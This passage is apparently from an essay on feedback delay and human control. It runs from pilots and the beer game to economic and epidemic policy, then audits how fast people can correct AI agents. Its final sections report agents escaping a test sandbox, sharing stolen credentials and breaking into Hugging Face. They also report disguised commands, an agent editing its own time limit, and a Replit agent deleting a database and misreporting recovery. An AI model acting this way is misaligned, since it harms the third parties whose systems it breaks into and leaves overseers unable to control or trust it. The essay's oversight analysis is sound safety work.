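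Practice helps too. In the same meta-analysis, drivers who had already taken over once in an experiment were faster the next time. Yet the Delft students did not get better at detecting changes over 16 runs, perhaps because nobody told them how well they had done. Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, regular simulator training. Since no simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of set responses.

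The evidence for keeping people partly engaged is less settled. The telerobot experiment supports doing so, but *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partly automated driving as mixed. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators had to check the computer and still make every decision themselves.

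A longer warning gives people time for the later stages, but they may not use it. Drivers in the meta-analysis took over sooner when the situation was more urgent, so a slow takeover after an early warning may only mean the driver saw no need to hurry. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed research on how takeover time, available time and performance are related, and offered a hypothesis as a basis for further work. A designer therefore cannot yet look up a sufficient warning time and has to test one.

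### A test protocol

Having a person at the controls is not evidence that the person can recover the machine. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, make this point about AI agents. They reviewed 240 testing practices but left the operator's ability to supervise for later work, partly because it requires experiments with people. Such an experiment could run as follows:

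1. **Set the time limit before the test.** Calculate how long the process takes to get from the fault to a state from which nobody can recover it, and start the clock at the fault. If errors grow at a rate of 0.5 per second and become unrecoverable at 20 times their starting size, the limit is (ln 20)/0.5, or six seconds.
2. **Choose faults that differ in how visible they are.** Include sudden failures, slow ones that the automation hides, changes that leave performance intact, and a failed alarm. Vary the moment at which they occur.
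3. **Keep the faults unannounced.** Let at least half an hour of normal operation pass first, because Bainbridge reports that even motivated people cannot keep watching an uneventful display effectively for much longer. Only a person's first fault is a real surprise, so analyse it separately. Include sessions without a fault to count unnecessary takeovers.
4. **Use the normal workload.** Test people with their usual amount of recent practice, not fresh from training. Give them their usual side tasks, which *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* sorts into visual, auditory, motor and mental demands. Someone who normally supervises four robots should have all four running, since waiting for attention also limits fan-out.
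5. **Measure until the machine is steady again.** Record all five stages, the largest error and any oscillation. Ask what the person thinks went wrong, and compare the answer with what they did.
6. **Judge the slowest recoveries, not the average.** The driving meta-analysis found that takeover times vary more where their mean is longer. If the standard deviation is half the mean and the times follow a log-normal distribution, one person in twenty takes more than 5.8 seconds when the mean is 3, and more than 11.7 when the mean is 6.
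7. **Test enough people.** If 20 people all recover in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it is below 5 per cent takes 59 people without a single failure.

If too many people miss the limit, the designer can slow the process, improve the displays or training, and test again with new people. When failures develop within seconds and without warning, Bainbridge advised making the response automatic, whatever the cost. She concluded that nobody should build the process if an automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

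## Whether tracking models apply to judgement and institutions

A pilot who takes back control has seconds to correct an error. A central bank, a health ministry or a company's purchasing department also corrects errors by feedback, but it decides by discussion and may wait months for the result. Someone who applies tracking research to such a body could be making any of three claims:

1. **The mathematics transfers.** The same combinations of gain and delay cause oscillation, whatever the time scale.
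2. **The form of adaptation transfers.** People learn how the process responds and allow for actions that have not yet taken effect.
3. **The measured parameters transfer.** Figures such as a delay of 0.2 seconds apply to officials as they do to pilots.

Each claim needs its own evidence. An institution might oscillate just as the mathematics predicts because its members fail to adapt as trackers do.

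### Kleinman's proposal for economic policy

At a workshop in Chicago in June 1973, David Kleinman asked whether the optimal control model, which he had helped develop for pilots, could also describe a person managing part of an economy. His paper *Towards Modeling Human Information Processing and Control in Economic Systems* (Kleinman, 1974) limited the question to one person acting on feedback, for example by adjusting a commodity's price or regulating the money supply.

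He expected the structure of the model to carry over. The official would estimate the state of the economy from noisy indicators, predict where it was heading, and choose the action that minimized a quadratic cost, a type of cost function economists already used. The official would decide whether to raise taxes based on whether the estimate had passed some limit, and deciding how much to raise them would be a separate control problem.

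Kleinman considered the internal model indispensable. If the model is right, the differences between what a person expects to see and what they see are random. An official whose inflation forecasts are too low month after month has a faulty internal model, and the pattern in the errors can help to correct it. Kleinman suggested that researchers could describe learning as this kind of correction.

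The human limits would change more. The delay in obtaining information would probably outweigh the time a person needs to process it. Indicators and decisions would come monthly or quarterly, so the official would gather information for a long time, decide, and then wait to see the effect, as people do when they steer submarines and supertankers. The model would omit the lag of the arm muscles, but public reaction might limit how fast a policy could change. Observation noise could represent errors in the official's internal model. Kleinman thought the average parameters from vehicle control would probably be little use, so analysts would have to estimate new ones from data.

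A major obstacle, he thought, was that nobody understood the dynamics of an economy well enough to say what internal model an official should have, whereas aircraft obey known physical laws. He therefore recommended starting with a small problem, such as the daily adjustment of a commodity price, and running laboratory experiments with experienced economists if real records were inadequate. He presented no economic data, so the paper is a research proposal rather than a test. He was confident that control theory could handle the slower time scale, but left open whether people behave the same way when they act only once a month.

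### Delayed feedback in epidemics and economies

The same equations describe a feedback loop whether its delay comes from nerves or from a queue at a laboratory. *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled* (Casella, 2020) tre ​ats a government as the controller of an unstable process. New infections grow exponentially, like the error in the critical tracking task, and the government tightens or relaxes restrictions according to test results.

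He fitted a simple model to the first outbreaks in China, Italy, France and Britain. Changes in infections took 9 to 12 days to show up in the reports, and he allowed another two to four days for deciding and acting. After the first slowdown in each country but before full lockdown, infections doubled every 4.3 to 5.8 days. Even without the time for deciding and acting, the growth rate multiplied by the delay is between 1.2 and 1.9, above the limit of 1 for a tracker who responds in proportion to the error.

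Casella set a stricter standard, under which a disturbance must always have less than twice the effect it would have without feedback. The delay then has to be shorter than about a quarter of the doubling time. By this standard, a government could hold an epidemic on a chosen path only if each infected person infected fewer than about 1.1 others. Halving the delay would raise the limit to 1.2.

Governments could still suppress the virus, because a strict lockdown removes the instability instead of continually correcting for it. The delay determines how early they have to act. In the fitted model, reported active cases peaked at eight times their level at the start of lockdown in Italy and ten times in France, so a government that waited until its hospitals were half full would have acted far too late.

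*Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022) proves a related result for restrictions that respond to late information. The loop becomes unstable if the delay is too long compared with the average time people are infectious, and the limit contains the same factor of π/2 as the limit for a tracker. In the simulations of *Covid-19 and Flattening the Curve* (2020), a simple feedback rule made an optimal policy more robust, but the paper notes that respected academics disagree about whether such strategies work. The theorems can't settle that disagreement without a reliable figure for how strongly restrictions act, and Casella cites an estimate that lockdowns cut transmission by between 10 and 80 per cent.

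Economists have also used the trade-off between countering slow and fast disturbances that constrained the X-29's designers. *Elements of a Theory of Design Limits to Optimal Policy* (Brock and Durlauf, 2004) applies a version of Bode's integral to policies that change at regular intervals.

Their formula gives the minimum amplification a policy must cause. Suppose a central bank acts once a quarter in an economy that would be stable without it. If it halves every fluctuation with a period longer than two years, it must amplify some faster fluctuation by at least 26 per cent. If it halves every fluctuation with a period longer than one year, it must at least double some faster one. Such a policy can still be worthwhile if the economy has few fast fluctuations to amplify.

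### Whether people allow for delay as trackers do

In the optimal control model, a trained tracker allows for stick movements that have not yet shown up on the screen. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) examines whether managers do something similar in the beer game, a board game developed at MIT. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and decide how much to order from the next player up the chain or, at the factory, how much to brew. New beer takes at least three weeks to arrive. The players may not discuss their plans, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1.

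Every player starts with 12 cases in stock, and customers buy four a week. In week 5 demand rises to eight cases and stays there. In the 11 games Sterman analysed, with 44 players who included students and senior executives, this one change set off swings in orders and stocks with an average period of 21 weeks. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week. The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings.

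The same rule, fitted to each player, explained an average of 71 per cent of the variation in orders:

order = expected demand + α·(S′ − S − β·L)

S is the player's stock, L is the supply line of beer ordered but not yet received, and S′ is a target. Each week the player orders a share α of the shortfall and takes into account a share β of the supply line. The best value for both is one, but the average β was 0.34. Sterman compares a player with a β of zero to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter walks past because the first one has not arrived.

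One factory manager had an α of 0.65 and a β of zero, meaning that the manager ignored the supply line. When β is zero and beer takes three weeks to arrive, each swing is larger than the last if α exceeds about 0.62, although the swings cannot grow indefinitely because orders cannot be negative. This manager's stock eventually reached 69 cases. Another team's factory manager had an α of 0.35 and counted the whole supply line, and that factory's orders varied less than the orders it received.

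Time pressure and confusion about the other players do not fully explain the result. In an earlier experiment by Sterman, people decided alone how much a simulated economy should invest, with full information and no time limit. They also produced large cycles and neglected investments already under way. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, repeated the beer game with players who knew the distribution of customer demand, and the swings persisted. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that in the same study, letting players see each other's stocks reduced the swings but did not eliminate them.

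The players also misjudged the cause. When Sterman asked them to sketch customer demand, most drew a large rise followed by a fall, although actual demand had risen once and then stayed constant. A manager who blames customers will try to forecast demand better, which does little to stop over-ordering.

AI agents built on language models have trouble with the same delays. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) reports that they also fail to count the whole supply line. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues cut costs by up to 80 per cent compared with student teams by using a capable model, shared data, limits on orders and carefully written instructions. But the agents could still make very different decisions when the same game was repeated, and the delayed loop amplified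 these differences towards the factory and over time.

Some delays are harder to handle than others. Brehmer and Elg, in *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, distinguish three:

- **Dead time** is the wait between a decision and the first response to it.
- **A time constant** is the time the action takes to have its effect.
- **An information delay** is the wait before the decision maker learns about that effect.

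Berndt Brehmer studied delays with a simulated forest fire, which people fought by sending out fire-fighting units. Brehmer and Nählinder report in *Achieving what cannot be done* that people in earlier experiments coped with the units' travel time but had considerable trouble with dead time and late reports. This may be because people can watch the units travel but have to infer the other delays.

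Even with travel time, people did not calculate how many units each fire needed. Brehmer and Nählinder gave ten students 28 scenarios, including nearby fires that needed one unit and distant ones that needed four. The students sent an average of 3.2 units to the nearby fires and 4.2 to the distant ones. They also moved nearly all their units into new positions before a fire started. In a second experiment, the researchers prevented 40 other students from doing this. These students performed worse and did not distinguish between the two kinds of fire.

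Brehmer and Elg then gave 46 students 60 practice fires and told them after each one whether their response had been the best possible. The students still did not learn the time constants and tended to send more units than necessary, which wastes resources but can work. Many American cities similarly require fire stations to be close enough to reach any burning house within a set number of minutes. This shortens the delay in advance, so nobody has to calculate how far the fire will spread before crews arrive.

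Some evidence points the other way. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) had people try to keep a stock at a target while each of their actions also changed the disturbance. People performed worse when this side effect was stronger, but he could not show that the length of its delay mattered. The effect of delay on human decisions may therefore depend on where in the process the delay occurs.

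### What practice changes

The comparison with trackers is unfair to the beer-game players because they made only a few dozen decisions in a single game. The crewmen in the space-station study needed about 100 trials to reach stable scores on the critical tracking task. In *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*, Fu and Gonzalez had 20 people play the distributor in 20 games of 52 weeks each, while a computer played the other roles. The average cost fell from 372 in the first game to 153 in the eleventh and 91 in the last.

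Half the players described their thinking aloud in those three games. The average number of references to the supply line rose from 2.1 to 6.6, and the average number of remarks about future planning rose from 0.5 to 7. In a second experiment, 20 other people used a screen that showed only the information they needed. Their first game cost 218, compared with 372 for the first group, but by the twentieth game they did hardly better than that group. The clearer display seems to have sped up learning more than it improved the final result.

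People can therefore learn to allow for delay, as the second claim requires. But demand rose and fell in the same order in every game, and the timing of each change varied by no more than two weeks either way. The players may have partly memorized the pattern, and only a game with a new pattern would show how much. The computer players also passed orders on without amplifying them, so the task was easier than the original.

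*Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* cites earlier studies in which people did not improve when they saw only the outcomes of their decisions. In the paper's own experiment, people managed simulated software projects, and those who received cognitive feedback, which explains how the parts of a task are related, did best.

Institutions rarely get as much practice as the players in the 20-game experiments, who made 1,040 ordering decisions each. A committee that decides once a quarter would need 260 years to make as many, and the economy would not reset to the same starting point after each mistake. Committee members may therefore know a great deal about the economy but be inexperienced at controlling it, so an analyst should not assume that they have adapted to it in the way the crossover law describes.

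The third claim has the least support. A processing delay of 0.2 seconds is negligible for an institution that waits weeks for its figures. The beer game did not provide standard replacement values either, because estimates of β ranged from zero to more than one. An analyst has to measure the institution's own delays and responses, as Kleinman expected.

### A three-month loop

Suppose a benefits office wants to keep its backlog of applications at 1,000. The office takes a month to compile the figures, a month to agree on a staffing change and a month to carry it out, so the loop delay is three months. The backlog is an integrator because it accumulates the difference between applications received and applications completed.

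A phase margin of 45 degrees limits the office to a crossover frequency of 0.26 per month, which means that for every 100 applications above the target, it adds enough staff to process 26 more a month. The office can barely reduce unpredictable swings with periods shorter than 30 months, according to the ten-delay result from the crossover model.

A better office would also keep track of the staff changes it had already ordered, as the best beer-game players did with their supply line. Ideally, it would know exactly what those changes would achieve and immediately order whatever was needed to remove the rest of the surplus. The remaining error would be the difference between the uncontrolled backlog now and the uncontrolled backlog three months ago. For a swing with a period of P months, the error's amplitude is 2·sin(3π/P) times that of the uncontrolled swing.

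| Period of the swing | Error if the office responds only to the backlog | Error if it also counts changes already ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 20% | 16% |
| 5 years | 42% | 31% |
| 30 months | 96% | 62% |
| 18 months | 195% | 100% |
| 1 year | 200% | 141% |

The percentages are relative to the error with fixed staffing. If applications swing 100 a month above and below their average in a yearly cycle, the backlog swings by about 190 either way with fixed staffing and by about 380 with the simple policy. Good bookkeeping lowers the boundary from a cycle of ten delays to one of six, or 18 months, but even the ideal office makes faster swings worse if it responds to them in this way.

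These figures are based on the assumptions that the office cannot foresee the change, that the delay and the strength of the response stay constant, and that the office can cut staff as easily as add them. They also depend on nobody else acting on the backlog and on applicants not reacting to the waiting time. If applications peak every September, the office can foresee the rise and hire people in July, just as a driver steers by the road ahead. If it reviews its figures only once a quarter, a change goes unseen for an average of six weeks, which lengthens the delay to 4.5 months and moves the ten-delay boundary to 45 months.

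### Disputed goals and changing processes

A tracking task has one target, which the experimenter sets. In an institution, people may disagree about what counts as an error. A minister may want a smaller backlog while the treasury wants fewer staff, so a backlog of 1,200 applications is too high for the minister but acceptable to the treasury. Kleinman recognized that different people express different objectives, but the optimal control model requires a single cost function.

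Several bodies may also respond to the same problem. Suppose the city council and the national government each add staff in response to the backlog, with the same three-month delay. Each chooses a response that would leave a 45-degree margin if it acted alone, but their combined response is twice as strong and leaves no margin. Kleinman explicitly left out control by teams. Sterman notes that in many markets no company knows how much its competitors have already ordered or started to build, so even a manager who counts their own supply line perfectly sees only part of the total.

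People inside the process also react to the controller. In Casella's data, case growth in France slowed well before the lockdown could have had any effect, possibly because the outbreak in Italy had frightened people. In *On the Limits of Monetary Policy*, Eusepi, Giannoni and Preston find that when long-term interest-rate expectations react too strongly to short-term rates, a central bank does best to act less aggressively. An aircraft doesn't form expectations about its pilot, so the tracking experiments don't include this effect.

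A describing function applies only while the person and the task stay much the same. An 82-second tracking run contains many cycles of the frequencies that matter, but recording ten cycles of a 30-month swing would take 25 years, during which the office's staff, its computers and the law it administers would probably change. The office's response may also be far stronger or weaker than planned. A loop with a 45-degree phase margin starts to oscillate indefinitely if its measures work twice as well as expected, and the estimates for lockdowns differed by a factor of eight.

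Defenders of the approach can reply that a model may bound performance without describing how anyone deliberates. If applications to the benefits office unexpectedly rise by 100 a month, the backlog grows by 300 before any response can take effect. This is true whether the decision comes from an expert, a committee or a formula, and whether or not the people involved agree on the target.

Brock and Durlauf's limit is more general. It covers every linear feedback rule that keeps the economy stable, whatever the policymaker's goals. The goals matter only in choosing between slow and fast fluctuations. *Design limits and dynamic policy analysis* (Brock, Durlauf and Rondina, 2008) extends such limits to economies in which people form rational expectations, so the theory can apply to a process that reacts to its controller.

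This defends the first claim well but does not support the other two. The bounds also depend on the model of the process. Brock and Durlauf stress that different models of the economy imply different limits, and Casella concedes that no theorem extends his limit to every possible policy. An institution can escape a feedback limit by foreseeing a disturbance, shortening the delay or changing the process itself, as a lockdown does. If it can do none of these, the bound may show that it cannot steer the process. Even when the bound allows control, an institution may still do badly, as the beer-game teams did when they spent ten times what they needed to.

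## How to judge whether people can steer a fast AI-driven process

An AI agent is a program that plans its own steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a command line. It may act every few seconds, while the people responsible for it need an hour to notice a fault, discuss it and respond. The agent can therefore take hundreds of actions before anyone corrects it. An audit of the whole loop, including the human response, can show which faults people can correct, which they can only stop, and which need an automatic limit.

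### A loop-delay audit

1. Name the outcome that people must control, in units someone can count. "Safe operation" is too vague, but the number of customer accounts with wrong settings will do.
2. Estimate how fast an uncorrected error grows. If it grows in proportion to its size, find the doubling time. If it grows steadily, find the amount per minute.
3. Find the point of irreversibility, after which nobody can undo the harm at an acceptable cost.
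4. Add up the delays for detection, diagnosis, decision and action. The clock starts when the process changes and stops when the correction takes effect. Where no record of a delay exists, write "unknown".
5. Check authority. For each correction, name the person who may order it, and find out whether that person is reachable at any hour and whether the system will obey.
6. Compare the loop delay with the growth rate and with the time left before the point of irreversibility.
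7. Run unannounced drills, like the takeover tests for individual supervisors, and replace the estimated delays with measured ones.

### A process with a one-hour loop

Suppose a company's AI agents maintain customer accounts, and a fault makes them copy wrong settings from one account to the next. The staff need 20 minutes to notice, 15 to find the cause, 15 to decide what to do and 10 to do it, so the loop delay is 60 minutes.

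If the staff respond in proportion to the number of wrong accounts, the growth bound from the critical tracking task applies, and the growth rate multiplied by the delay must stay below one. With a 60-minute delay, the errors must take longer than 60 × ln 2, or about 42 minutes, to double. That limit is optimistic, because trained trackers lost control at growth rates about two-thirds of the bound, which here would mean a doubling time of about 63 minutes. An incident team may behave differently.

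If errors accumulate without multiplying, the crossover model's result applies instead, and feedback reduces unpredictable disturbances only if their periods are longer than about ten times the delay. With a one-hour delay, that means periods longer than about ten hours. At a phase margin of 45 degrees, this feedback cuts a daily swing to about a third of its size but more than doubles a swing that repeats every five hours.

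Stopping a process is easier than steering it. Suppose the company can repair up to 500 accounts before customers suffer lasting losses. If the errors double every 30 minutes, proportional correction fails, but a complete stop can still work. The errors quadruple during the one-hour response, so the company has to start before they pass 125.

| Doubling time | Growth in 60 minutes | Proportional correction | Most wrong accounts when the response starts |
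|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 64-fold | Fails | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 4-fold | Fails | 125 |
| 42 minutes | 2.7-fold | At the limit | 184 |
| 2 hours | 1.4-fold | Possible | 353 |

If the errors doubled every 10 minutes, the response would have to start by the seventh wrong account, and ordinary mistakes might produce that many every day. The company could instead let its agents change at most 50 accounts an hour without approval. Even if every change were wrong, it would then take ten hours to reach 500 errors, and a one-hour response would be quick enough. The automatic limit handles the fast part of the problem, as an aircraft's inner loop does, and people choose the limit.

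### When the bounds fail

These calculations assume that people can correct an error gradually, which is impossible when an action is irreversible. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, the error reaches its full size in one step, and even a one-second loop would be too slow. People have to act beforehand, by withholding permission, requiring approval or making the system delay every deletion by a day.

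Instructions alone may not be enough to steer an AI agent. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) recall that a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 even though its user had repeatedly restricted changes. The agent then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible.

The bounds also don't account for limits on how much people can correct. If staff can repair 100 accounts an hour and the errors double every two hours, new errors outpace repairs once about 290 accounts are wrong. The growth rate may also change if an agent meets an obstacle and finds another route.

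### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million because of a fault that lasted about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the sequence in its 2013 order against the firm. Knight had put new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. On the eighth, incoming orders activated an old function that should have stopped trading once it had filled an order. But Knight had earlier moved the counter of filled shares to another part of the program, so the function kept trading. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

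Knight needed to control the size of its holdings. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of others. Together, these positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. The account involved had a $2 million limit, which the trades would have passed in under a second at that rate, but no automatic control enforced it. Most of the trades were binding as soon as they happened.

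Only some of the delays are public. Knight's systems began emailing staff about the error at 8:01 a.m. and sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC's account does not give separate times for detection, diagnosis and decision in the 45 minutes after the opening.

Knight owned the servers and so had the authority to intervene, but it had no procedures for such an incident. Its technicians made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated the old function there too. A faster team would have lost less money, but once trading began, only an automatic block could have enforced the $2 million limit. People did have almost an hour and a half before the opening to find the fault.

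Knight's software was an automated trading system, not an AI agent. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) points out that such systems carry out strategies that analysts wrote in advance, whereas an agent generates its course of action as it runs. A cap on total holdings would work for either, but a list of forbidden steps is harder to write for an agent because nobody knows beforehand which steps it will try.

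### What circuit breakers can and cannot do

Stock exchanges use automatic circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far. In the United States, all stock trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 per cent. These two pauses do not apply late in the afternoon. If the index falls 20 per cent, trading stops for the rest of the day. Other rules keep each stock's price within a band around its recent average, and pause trading in that stock for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

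A pause gives people time to catch up if it lasts longer than their loop delay. In a market, even a very short pause may help by giving buyers time to return. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an automatic rule stopped trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds, which was too short for anyone to diagnose the crash. US regulators reported that the future's price then steadied and recovered, but many individual stocks kept falling because the pause did not cover them.

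A circuit breaker cannot cancel trades that have already happened or repair faulty software. It also responds only to what it measures. The single-stock breakers of 2012 were triggered by price moves of 10 per cent within five minutes, and did not operate in the first 15 minutes of the trading day. Knight could build up billions of dollars in holdings across 154 stocks without moving every price that far. A breaker may also speed up a fall if traders hurry to sell before it triggers. China suspended its new market-wide breakers in January 2016 after they ended trading early on two of their first four days.

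The equivalents for an AI agent are spending caps, limits on actions per hour, and passwords that expire. The agent has to be unable to change them. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes tests of an automated research system called The AI Scientist. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of shortening the experiments.

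### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the times of enough events for a partial audit.

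The outcome to control was the agents' access to systems outside the test. METR reports that more than 50 agents had joined the board within a few hours of the first message, which gives a rough idea of how fast cooperation spread. If "a few" means three to six, their number doubled every 32 to 64 minutes, a range that includes the 42-minute bound for a one-hour loop. This growth could not continue for long, because it was limited by the number of agents OpenAI was running.

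One irreversible step came at 04:38 on 11 July (all times are UTC), when a Hugging Face server first disclosed secret credentials to an agent. The credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later. Hugging Face could cancel them, but could not undo the copying that agents had already done with them.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First internet access (8 July, 00:06) to first disclosure of credentials | 3 days 4.5 hours |
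| First disclosure to first command run on a Hugging Face server | 11.5 hours |
| First internet access to the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests (19 July, 12:03) | 11.5 days |
| That alert to the start of the shutdown (17:37) | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| That alert to the discovery of a link with Hugging Face | Some time on 20 July |
| Start of the intrusion to its detection by Hugging Face | Not in the company's disclosure |

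The agents had internet access for more than three days before the first disclosure, so a response within a few hours would have been fast enough to prevent the break-in. The failures were in detection and judgement. An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over the service that supplied their software. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents soon found another way out. OpenAI says the leaders of its incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

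Individual steps were much too fast for people to stop. The credentials were disclosed only three minutes after an agent uploaded a malicious file. With a one-hour control loop starting at that moment, people would have been too late to protect the first credentials but could have stopped the agents before they ran any commands on Hugging Face's servers.

Authority was divided between OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop the agents but did not know about the attack. Hugging Face could close its systems, but when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it still did not know which AI model was behind the intrusion. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, treats this problem as central. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can stop them all, but once agents cross into other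 organisations or the open internet, a failure may be beyond any single organisation's control. An audit should then include the time it takes to find and contact whoever can act. In this case, it took four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure on 16 July to discover that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

The alert of 19 July concerned a different attack, on OpenAI's own systems. Agents read 956 stored secrets 2 hours 40 minutes after the alert, while staff were investigating. OpenAI has since set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a warning from its monitors. If staff cannot rule out a false alarm in another 30 minutes, they should pause the activity. Under these limits, stopping the activity would take at most an hour plus the time needed to carry out the pause, which could have stopped the agents on 19 July before they read the secrets.

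OpenAI also estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but METR did not examine OpenAI's investigation or its planned changes. Drills could check the new targets, preferably at weekends, since the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a Saturday or Sunday. They should also include an alert that nobody answers, because OpenAI is still developing a system to end tests automatically in that case.

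### The case that oversight of agents is nominal

Some researchers doubt that better targets will be enough. Passi and Singh argue that people oversee an agent in name only when they have a pause button but cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. They say effective oversight requires people to understand the system, observe its actions, control its behaviour and intervene in time, and that intervention depends on the other three.

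Part of the evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers test how well agents do ordinary scientific tasks. Agents sometimes seemed to finish a task, but a closer look showed that they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. The fieldwork shows that experts can miss a failure if they check only the final result. It provides less evidence about emergencies, because the team examined the agents' records after each run instead of watching the agents live.

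A well-documented problem is that AI agents can produce more activity than people can review. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), as quoted on skybrian's link page, counts about 17,600 recovered actions in four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds. A person who needed half a minute to judge each action would have fallen behind even working without sleep. METR's three investigators had so many long transcripts that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7 per cent of the evaluated transcripts, so the records may mislead a reviewer.

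*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also argues that overseeing agents wears down the skills that oversight requires. People who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop reading them closely. In one study the paper reviews, experienced programmers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The paper also cites research that links AI use to weaker critical thinking and loss of skill.

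The evidence for inattention is more direct than the evidence for lasting decline. Much of the evidence for decline comes from chatbots, essay writing and older kinds of automation, so it makes a decline among agent supervisors plausible but does not show how fast it happens. Mitchell and colleagues still favor human oversight. They want developers to build in deliberate pauses and clearer displays, and employers to rotate supervisors and keep their skills in practice.

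### The case for steering through goals and limits

Defenders of human control can accept most of this and still argue that people need not approve every action, just as a pilot does not move each of an aircraft's control surfaces individually. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people set rules, limits and values before an agent starts, and specify when it must hand a decision back. Afterwards, people inspect the results and revise the rules. This moves most of the supervisor's work from Sheridan's monitoring stage to planning, instructing and learning.

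Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Checking every reply would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but she can forbid it to share unpublished results and require it to pass on any message from a journalist. Their argument is philosophical, not experimental. They recognise that the rules may be incomplete, that the agent may misunderstand or break them, and that the later inspection may miss the failure.

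The July incident shows that these risks are real. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task, and also got through technical barriers. Goals and permissions therefore constrain agents only as well as they are enforced, so a drill should test the enforcement mechanism as well as the people.

Selective review also needs a rule for when to look. Yan and colleagues propose one that assumes errors cluster, because an agent may build on its own mistake. In their model, each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. If each incident directly triggers 0.8 others on average, a single incident leads to five in total, including itself. If closer checking lowers the figure to 0.5, the total falls to two.

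Yan and colleagues first tested whether past errors help to predict later ones. In 78 recorded sessions of coding agents, containing 52 incidents, a model that used the history of errors predicted new ones better than a similar model without it. They found the same in a second dataset, with 270 failures among 9,017 decisions. They call these analyses exploratory, partly because the labels for the coding errors are provisional.

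They then used a computer simulation to find out when a person should take over and when the agent should resume. The learned strategy did better than leaving either the person or the agent permanently in charge. But they assumed in the simulation that checking reduces the spread of errors, so the result does not show that real supervisors can achieve this.

It also assumes that the supervisor sees every incident promptly. Suppose each incident triggers 0.5 others on average, and its direct effect fades with a time constant of 20 minutes. More than three-quarters of the follow-up incidents then happen within an hour, before a supervisor with a one-hour loop can act. Yan and colleagues suggest that such delays may make continuous supervision more valuable than waiting for problems to appear.

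Oversight is more likely to exist in name only when people must approve or correct individual actions at the agent's speed. People can still steer if automatic limits hold without the agent's cooperation and leave them enough time to respond. An organisation cannot tell whether its system meets these conditions unless it has measured its loop delay.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. Article 14 requires developers to design each high-risk AI system so that people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

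These duties are not yet in force. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The rules will also not cover many agents, because the Act counts a system as high-risk only if it is part of certain regulated products or has a use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or justice. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to manage serious risks.

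Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not set a maximum response time, so a company could provide a stop button and trained staff and still have a loop delay longer than the time to irreversible harm. Baum and colleagues argue that rules set in advance could count as oversight under the article. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach poorly suited to systems designed to work largely without people.

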